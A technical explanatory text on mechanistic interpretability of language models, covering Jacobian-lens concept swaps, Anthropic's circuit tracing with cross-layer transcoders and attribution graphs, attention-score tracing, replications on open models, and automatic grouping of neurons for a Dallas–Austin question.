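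The tuned lens was worse than the other two methods at showing unspoken steps, because it tended to skip ahead to the answer. Nanda's explanation is that a fitted map like the tuned lens predicts what the model will have computed by the last layer, including conclusions it has not yet reached. A gradient instead describes the effect of a change too small to set off much further processing.

Unlike the second-order effects in CLIP, these gradients include changes in where later heads attend. This seems to matter little here, because freezing the attention patterns did not change the main results.

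### Exchanging one concept for another

A word in the readout may only be correlated with the model's answer. To test whether the state behind it affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the model. Each token has its own direction in the stream, given by its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. The researchers measured how much of each of two tokens' directions the stream contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. A stream with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

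Making this exchange at every token position for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. On 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the exchange produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A simpler possible explanation for this result is that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", so the exchange alters the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared exchanging the intermediate concepts with exchanging the answers at different depths. Exchanging the concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

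They also tested whether one direction works in many contexts, as averaging assumes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent as expected. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

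The token directions account for a small part of the stream but much of its effect on these answers. For 90 prompts with an intermediate step, the team found a direction for the unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the concept. They then split this direction into two parts, one that 25 token directions could rebuild and the remainder. The first part typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant token directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials.

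Other tests show that a readout can list a word that doesn't affect how the model does the task. In one, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, even though "Spanish" appeared in the readout for that task too.

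The lens can also miss information that the model uses. A model has to track the length of each line to break text at a regular width, yet almost no numbers appeared in the readout while it did so. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

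### A partial replication

After Anthropic shared a draft with them, Nanda and two junior researchers tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They built the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They found similar effects for translation and for recognizing misspelled words, but their poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in their experiments or the weaker model could explain those failures.

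On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the concepts had some effect, but swapping the answers always worked better. Nanda suggests that these questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", so replacing "France" would change the answer even if the model never worked out the country first. He thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude because of the test at different depths, and he accepts the main finding that the model stores and uses intermediate concepts.

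He also criticises the method itself for averaging gradients, which he considers crude. He expects this to give noisy directions, miss some concepts and produce false positives. He expects the noise to do more harm in interventions than in readouts, because removing an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening it also strengthens the error. He would therefore rely on the lens more for generating explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

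### What a list of tokens leaves out

Each direction belongs to one token, so the basic lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. If a model's vocabulary has a separate token for each digit, the lens has no direction for the number 22. *J-Space* adds that some tokens are fragments of words and others have several meanings, which makes the lists harder to interpret.

The lens's findings therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and his collaborators saw such phrases in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Pushing the stream away from the directions for these phrases made the model less likely to recognize a pun or a poem, although removing the directions had little effect. Nanda suspects that English-language models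 have similar states that no single token can reveal. These results are preliminary.

The lens's readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. The effects of a state there may depend heavily on the rest of the text, or may not be describable by any single linear map. The lens is therefore least useful in the layers closest to a state's causes in the input.

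Averaging can also hide an effect completely if its sign depends on the context. In the toy network, y changes with x1 at a rate of 3 in some contexts and −1 in others. If the rate is 3 in a quarter of the contexts, the average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0. The lens would then show no effect of x1 on y, although x1 affects y in every context.

Something similar could happen with a direction that makes a language model name the opposite of a word. After "hot", strengthening the direction might raise the logit of "cold" by 4 and lower the logit of "hot" by 4, and after "cold" it would do the reverse. If the two contexts are equally common, both average effects are zero, so the direction adds neither word to the readout. Exchanging concepts would not reveal the omission, because the researcher chooses what to exchange from the directions the lens provides.

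## Tracing how a model completes an acronym

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an internal state tends to promote, but not the inputs that produced the state or the later units that used it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the whole chain from input to output, one prompt at a time. In its main example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. "DAG" is also a single token, so the model has to find all three letters at once.

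Their method produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features and most likely outputs, and each edge is one node's contribution to another. The researchers first replaced the model's MLP layers to make these contributions easy to calculate.

### A transcoder that writes to many layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. With one transcoder per layer, a piece of information often shows up as a long chain of nearly identical features. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer and normalization then shrinks everything already in it, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features.

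A cross-layer transcoder can merge such a chain into one feature. Each feature reads the stream at one layer, but it writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the rebuilt MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))
ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k → ℓ) a(k), over all layers k up to and including ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over the layers, and penalises active features. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%.

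Paths through the resulting graphs are shorter. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path length from input to output was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. But merging can hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this exchange, so it is wrong if the original model works that way.

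### An exact copy for one prompt

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the rebuilt ones gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared its most likely next token with the original model's on a varied set of texts, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed about half the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, so the errors build up.

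A model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers built a local replacement model for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded its attention patterns and normalization factors, and held them fixed. They also added a constant error term to every rebuilt MLP output. For example, if the real output at some coordinate is 5 and the features produce 4.4, the error term is 0.6.

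On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The error terms would guarantee this even if the transcoder were useless, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. As with the simplified model behind RelP, the replacement and the original can still respond differently to changes.

### Contributions that add up

Fixing attention and normalization makes every route between two features linear if it passes through no other feature. The stream that a feature t reads is the sum of contributions from the input tokens, earlier features and error terms. Some contributions arrive directly and others through attention heads, which now only multiply them by fixed numbers.

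The feature's pre-activation, the number it computes before applying its threshold, is the dot product of this stream with its encoder vector. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so

h(t) = Σ a(s) × w(s → t), over all earlier nodes s

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, which counts as 1 for tokens and error terms. The virtual weight w(s → t) adds up every linear route from what s writes to what t reads. Each term in the sum is the weight of one edge:

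edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

A feature's incoming edges therefore sum to its pre-activation. Suppose a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 4, and one attention head puts half of its attention on that word. If the head turns the feature's output into a vector whose dot product with t's encoder is 0.6, the virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the other edges into t add up to 0.6, its pre-activation is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8.

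The effect of removing a feature can differ from the value of its edge. If t has a threshold of 1, removing the "Digital" feature lowers t's pre-activation from 1.8 to 0.6. That is below the threshold, so t switches off and its activation falls by 1.8 rather than 1.2.

The calculation extends the one Dunefsky and colleagues used for ordinary transcoders. It also resembles RelP, which fixes attention and normalization in the same way but traces neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain in *circuit-tracer* (2025), a paper on an open software library for the method, that one backward pass from a feature gives the exact values of all its incoming edges in the frozen model.

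### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output through all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the edges entering the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. If N is the table of these shares, then N² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

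B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum covers every path, but the computer only has to invert one matrix. For example, suppose a feature supplies 10% of a logit's input directly and 40% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the logit's. The first feature's influence is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between promoting and suppressing. In the toy network at x1 = x2 = 1, the edges into y are 2 from a, −3 from b and 2 from c, and a is the only unit that feeds c. The influence of a is therefore 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7, and that of b is 3/7. A reader can tell from these numbers that both units matter, but has to look at the original edges to see that they oppose each other.

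Pruning keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence, and then keeps the most important edges between them. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The table shows this trade-off for another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The table's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

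| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This score means something different from completeness in the name circuit, where researchers ablated the circuit and measured what remained of the behaviour. The score here comes from the graph's own edges, so a high score does not show that the original model would still answer correctly with only these features.

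### Labelling the features

To label a feature, the researchers look at the texts that activate it, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. The texts are usually enough to label features in early layers, many of which respond to one word or a few related words. In late layers, many features are easier to describe by the token they promote, with labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labeling them often takes all three kinds of evidence.

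Relying on one kind of evidence can lead to mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, has a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers first thought the feature represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 often came next in the example texts. They discovered the mistake only when they tested the feature on every addition problem with numbers below 100.

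Many features also seem too specific. No feature was active in all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", so this transcoder has no general "say 'during'" feature. Larger transcoders had more specialised features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge related features into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, but all three promote the same later features. Only the word's first letter, D, matters here, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit.

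They group features by hand because no automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. Manual grouping involves judgement, so a researcher who already has an explanation in mind can choose groups that fit it.

### From three words to three letters

The simplified graph for the acronym has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for its first letter in the correct position. For example, "Digital" promotes "say D_" and "Analytics" promotes "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These then promote features that combine letters, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG".

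Each word's features also have direct edges to the logit, through attention heads alone. Two other groups of features, one active inside an acronym and one active after an N that begins an acronym, support the answer without identifying its letters. The word "National" has very little influence. This makes some sense because the prompt already contains its N, but the model still has to skip the word when it chooses the remaining letters.

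The "Digital" features activate on texts about digital things, and nothing in those texts suggests spelling. The role of these features in this prompt is clear only from their edges to the letter features.

### Changing features in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by changing features and observing the original model's response. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Adding its altered output at every layer during an ordinary run could count the change twice, because the change in layer 2 might already alter the output of layer 3. To avoid this, they calculated the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, held them at those values, and let the model respond only after that range. They also kept the attention patterns fixed.

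For the acronym, the researchers reversed the sign of every activation in a group of features. Reversing the features for each word reduced the activity of the features for its letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". The "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. As expected from the graph, reversing them had less effect on the output when those layers were also held fixed, because the later groups could no longer respond.

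These tests provide limited evidence. With attention fixed, changing one feature will almost certainly have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, because the edges between them were calculated from the same weights. The tests mainly show whether the effect continues through later steps to the output. For each group of features, the researchers also used the range of layers that suppressed the answer most. Reversing "say _A" at its normal strength had little effect on the answer, and a clear effect appeared only at five times that strength. The researchers suspect that such strong changes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

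In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph and measured how the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activations did. However, each ablation covered only a few layers, starting at the feature's own layer.

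The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, their directions gradually diverged and their sizes could become very different, especially with larger transcoders.

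Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalization partly causes the errors in size. If a change doubles the length of the stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, but the local replacement model still divides by the old number. The tests therefore support short stretches of a graph much better than they support precise predictions about an effect many layers later.

### Errors without causes and features that stay silent

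An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It can raise a logit or activate a feature, but the graph cannot show what caused it or what it means. A single error term can therefore break an otherwise complete path from the input tokens to the output. On one prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80, and a graph from ordinary transcoders had 0.78. But the share of the influence on the output that could be traced all the way back to the input tokens was 0.61 for the first graph and 0.37 for the second.

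Errors sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. The researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and irregular capital letters. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. Large errors are more likely on such text because it is unlike most of the transcoder's training data.

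The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be important. Haiku has features that promote "can't answer" responses, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question, a researcher may need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when a researcher already suspects which comparison matters, but millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

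### Why a head attended to one word

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" has so little influence because it mainly affects where attention heads attend. The graph can't show this because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. In other prompts, this missing step is the most important one. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that heads copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why they attended to that word.

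Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain such choices. The score a head gives to a pair of positions is a query times a key, and both are linear functions of the stream. If a sparse autoencoder breaks each stream into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a(i) × a(j) × M(i, j) + terms for constants and errors

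Here i is a feature at the query position, j is a feature at the key position, and M(i, j) is a number computed from the head's weights. If the two features have activations of 2 and 3 and M(i, j) is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already attributed attention scores to features.

The researchers also have to know which heads carried each contribution. This is difficult with transcoders because two features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge can pass through several heads in parallel but never through a chain. However, MLP layers again lie between the features,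 so contributions through them are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the features for such names from the keys of the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most, and Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". When they also held the other heads' attention fixed, they could get the same effect by changing less than half as many heads. The other heads therefore seem to compensate, as they do in the name circuit.

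Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The researchers expected the method to show Haiku recalling the banana's colour and then comparing it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and a different set did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The same heads helped to distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones.

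A score still explains only part of a head's attention, because the attention each position receives also depends on the scores at all the others. A word can lose attention simply because another word's score has increased. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions matter most. Error terms also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question, they showed that heads attended to features for "correct answer", but error terms kept them from fully tracing how the model had identified that answer.

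### Different mechanisms with the same output

Better reconstruction would reduce the error terms, but the features could still work differently from the original model. A note on Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that published both of these Anthropic studies, illustrates this with a layer that computes absolute values. Two units are enough for each number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the pair (3, −2), two of the four units are active. But if this pair appeared very often in training, a transcoder could learn a single feature that recognises it and outputs (3, 2). This feature would be just as accurate on the pair with fewer active features, but it would output a memorised answer instead of calculating the absolute values.

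Cross-layer transcoders can also diverge from the underlying model because their features can write past intermediate layers. Suppose one layer of the model detects that two facts are both true, and the next layer uses that result to produce an answer. A cross-layer feature could detect both facts and write the answer directly into the second layer's output. The second step then needs no active feature of its own, so the penalty on active features favours this shortcut.

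*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this problem in a small logical model whose true mechanism was known. The transcoders replaced multi-step circuits with sums of single steps that produced the same behaviour. In real language models, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. This finding is preliminary, and the disagreement alone does not show which circuit is wrong. Still, the short paths in cross-layer graphs may be partly a product of training.

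### Connections that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To describe a connection on all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues leave out attention and extend the fixed connection strength that Dunefsky and colleagues calculated between transcoder features. For features s and t, this virtual weight is

V(s, t) = (sum of what s writes to the layers before t) · encoder of t

Interference makes virtual weights hard to interpret. Features share the same space, as neurons in a dense model do, so almost every pair has some virtual weight. Even a large weight may have no effect if the two features are never active together. Many of the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active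 together.

The researchers tried to remove interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s, t) × average of a(s)a(t) / average of a(t)

A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes zero. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the average activation of s, weighted by the activation of t, is 4. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

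The adjustment creates its own problems. It makes some connections with tiny weights strong just because their features often occur together. It also discards the most effective kind of suppression, because if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together and their adjusted weight is zero.

### Adding two numbers

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could restrict the set of features instead. They gave Haiku all 10,000 problems of the form a + b with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. With the unrelated features gone, most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. The small domain also let them plot each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, which shows exactly which of these problems activate it.

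For 36 + 59, the graph has several parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Features for such combinations work like entries in a lookup table. Other paths estimate the size of the result, one of them at roughly 92, and together the paths give 95.

The researchers could explain why the model needs this intermediate step. At that point, a feature's pre-activation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. For any such feature,

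h(1 + 4) + h(2 + 3) = h(1 + 3) + h(2 + 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need high values for both terms on the left. At least one of the terms on the right would then also be high enough to activate the feature, so it would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. A general feature for a sum therefore requires at least two steps.

When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although by the same reasoning 6 + 6 should have led to 92. The two paths are thus fairly independent, but exact answers can't be predicted from this explanation.

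Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues raise a broader doubt about transcoders in an August 2025 joint review by five organisations. Kantamneni and Tegmark have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those of trigonometry, but transcoders do not recover this structure. Transcoders are trained to produce accurate outputs with few active features, and they can do both by splitting a smooth curve into many separate features. The lookup table may therefore partly reflect how the transcoder represents a more regular mechanism.

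### Replications on open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Anthropic's models, but they can test the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public code library for this. Hanna and colleagues report that the library now handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Neuronpedia later added a tool that also traces attention.

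Lindsey and colleagues report that these replications generally produced sensible graphs, with some missing pieces and some features that nobody could interpret. Like the acronym model, the open models have features for spelling, such as "begins with the letter A". These features often match the relevant spelling imperfectly. For example, to find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for "-ent" itself. The reviewers do not know whether the models really combine rough rules or whether the transcoders have split one mechanism into pieces.

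The most informative replication used a task with a known circuit. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found that certain neurons in GPT-2 small help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by suppressing years before the first date and promoting later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model. The replacement model reached a token accuracy of 59%, and some of the transcoder's features were relevant to the task.

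But these features divided the task differently. The one with the largest effect on "18" promoted high numbers whatever the first date was, so it could promote 62 even when the first date was 1790. Another had an effect only when the first date ended in a number from 6 to 14, and it promoted years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire had chosen the features from a single prompt about 1711, so features suited to that date were bound to be prominent. Many such features, each for a different range, could together produce the general rule that the neurons showed more directly, but a graph for one prompt would not reveal this.

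Attempts to improve the transcoders have had mixed results. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders gave modestly more complete graphs than ordinary ones with a similar number of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues also describe training ordinary transcoders, with an added linear connection, to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The difference in predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the share of influence that could be traced to the input also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

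The computation needed to train a cross-layer transcoder is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a model of 2 billion parameters takes about 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for a model of 9 billion parameters takes more than 3,800. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a library for training them at larger scales. The alternative is to leave the MLP layers in place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* did this and repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using the model's own neurons.

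## Neurons behind the answer to a question about Dallas

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a language model could use a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the question through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the second route. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al.) reports a very similar route through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both teams had to sort the units by hand, which can take an hour or two for a single attribution graph. Researchers have since tried to automate this step, and their methods differ in how much they use a unit's causes and effects.

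### The route through Texas

Arora and colleagues used RelP to score each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the model's five highest logits. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of this sum, which left 257 for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The sorting took some judgement. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description mainly about Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has one about words ending in "un".

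The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's most likely answer, and the changes fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. Because they picked a multiplier for each group, these tests show whether a group can change the answer but don't measure how much it normally affects it.

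They also tested a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on all 50 questions in their dataset. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could switch the most likely answer from the capital to the state on most questions. Answering "Texas" instead of "Austin" is the mistake one would expect from a model that had identified the state but not its capital.

### Two vectors for each neuron

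The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and sorting the rest by hand for every question would be slow. *ADAG*, published by the same researchers in April 2026, groups and labels neurons automatically. People usually label a unit using the texts that most activate it and the tokens that the logit lens shows it promoting. The researchers object that this evidence focuses on the token where the unit is active, while a neuron active at "capital" may depend on a word much earlier in the text and affect one much later.

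They instead describe a neuron on a given prompt by an attribution profile, which consists of two vectors. The input attribution has one entry for each token in the prompt, and the output contribution has one entry for each likely next token:

Attr(u) = (x₁ · ∂u/∂x₁, …, xₙ · ∂u/∂xₙ)
Contrib(u) = (u × ∂y₁/∂u, …, u × ∂yₘ/∂u)

Here u is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for token i, and yⱼ is the logit of candidate j. The gradients come from RelP's modified backward pass. If a neuron's activation is 2, and its gradients are 0.5 for the "Austin" logit and −0.25 for the "Texas" logit, its output contribution is (1, −0.5).

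In the toy network at x1 = x2 = 1, units a and b both have an input attribution of (1, 1), but their output contributions are 6 and −3, respectively. The profile therefore distinguishes them, even though exactly the same examples activate both.

The researchers exclude one token from the input attribution, the marker that opens every text. The marker is always the same, so it doesn't help label a neuron. But in later layers, most of a neuron's attribution goes to this marker, and the researchers suspect this is because attention heads tend to direct spare attention to the first position. The profile of a neuron in these layers therefore covers less than half of its attribution.

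### Causes and effects many tokens away

To find out how far back in the text a neuron's causes are, Arora and colleagues picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama. For each neuron, they found the passages in 1,000 web documents that activated it most, and calculated how much of its input attribution came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and less and less of it in deeper layers.

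Effects showed the opposite pattern. In 100 documents, the researchers looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the actual next word. In the first layer, this neuron was at a token before the last one more than half the time. In later layers, it was more often at the last token.

Both patterns make sense in a transformer, because a late neuron reads a stream to which many attention layers have already brought information from other positions, while an early neuron's output still has many attention layers ahead that can carry it to other positions. The Dallas question depends on both, because "Dallas" is several tokens before the point where the model has to produce "Austin". The study cut each document to 128 tokens, so it can't show how far causes and effects reach in long texts.

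### Grouping neurons by both vectors

To compare two neurons, the researchers calculate the cosine similarity of their input attributions, A, and of their output contributions, C. They replace negative values with zero and take the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

Suppose the input attributions of neurons p and q to "Dallas" and "capital" are (4, 3) and (3, 4), so A is 0.96. If their contributions to "Austin" and "Texas" are (2, 1) and (1, 2), C is 0.8 and the similarity is about 0.87. If q's contributions were (−1, −2) instead, C would be −0.8, which is replaced by zero, so the similarity would also be zero. An ordinary average of 0.96 and −0.8 would still be positive, at 0.08.

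The researchers average this similarity over all the prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit. They then apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal table of its row sums, the method calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

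and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and neurons with similar entries go into the same group. The researchers choose k, the number of groups, by hand.

With 64 groups for the 50 capitals questions, almost no group contained two neurons with completely opposite effects. When common clustering methods were applied to the two vectors joined together, 10% to 23% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects. The groups are not sharply separated, however. Their silhouette score, which compares how similar neurons are to their own group and to the nearest other group, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. One alternative scored 0.27, but its groups were much less even in size, and 5% of the pairs within them had opposite effects.

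In the toy network, units a and b have a similarity of 0, so the method would not merge a strong promoter and a strong suppressor into one weak unit. A weakness of this similarity is that a and c score 1, even though a is a cause of c, because both depend equally on x1 and x2 and both raise y. Each profile extends back to the input and forward to the output, so successive steps on the same route can have identical profiles.

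### Scoring a description by simulation

After grouping the neurons, Arora and colleagues average the profiles in each group and have language models describe the averages. They score the descriptions with a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. One model, the explainer, writes a description from the prompts with the important tokens highlighted. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and the plain prompts, and predicts a score for every token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual token scores.

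For output contributions, the explainer receives a list of possible next tokens, each with a score from −10 to 10. The simulator then predicts these scores from the description. Suppose the actual scores for four tokens are 10, 4, 0 and −6, and the simulator predicts 5, 2, 0 and −3. The correlation is 1, although every nonzero prediction is half the actual score. The test therefore measures whether a description identifies the right tokens and ranks them sensibly, not whether it conveys how strong the effects are.

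The researchers compared the explainer with a human expert on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question. Their average scores for inputs were nearly equal, at 0.774 for the explainer and 0.779 for the expert. For outputs, the explainer scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The largest difference was for the "Dallas" group's outputs, where the explainer scored 0.946 and the expert 0.610. The expert did better on the inputs of "say Austin", scoring 0.665 to the explainer's 0.437.

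This comparison favours the model. The researchers sampled 20 of its descriptions for each group and kept the one with the highest score. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 had improved the scores considerably. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was also both the explainer and the simulator, and it may work better with its own phrasing than with a person's.

Even the best of 20 descriptions can be poor. The input description for a group related to Florida mentions Tucson and Birmingham, neither of which is in Florida. The group's output description correctly mentions Jacksonville and the first part of "Tallahassee". Another model condenses each pair of descriptions into a short label, and these labels are unstable. One group is labeled "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's tables and "state tokens" in another.

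### Silencing the groups

A description can match a profile without predicting what happens when someone changes the neurons. The researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted this by setting each group's activations to zero and running the original model. The table shows the results for the Dallas question. A group whose label begins with "not" suppresses the tokens named in the label.

| Group silenced | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternatives |
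|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
| "capital city first token" | below 0.2% | "Texas" 93.4%, "Oklahoma" 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | "Texas" 9.3% |
| "not southern capitals" | 98.4% | "Texas" 1.2% |

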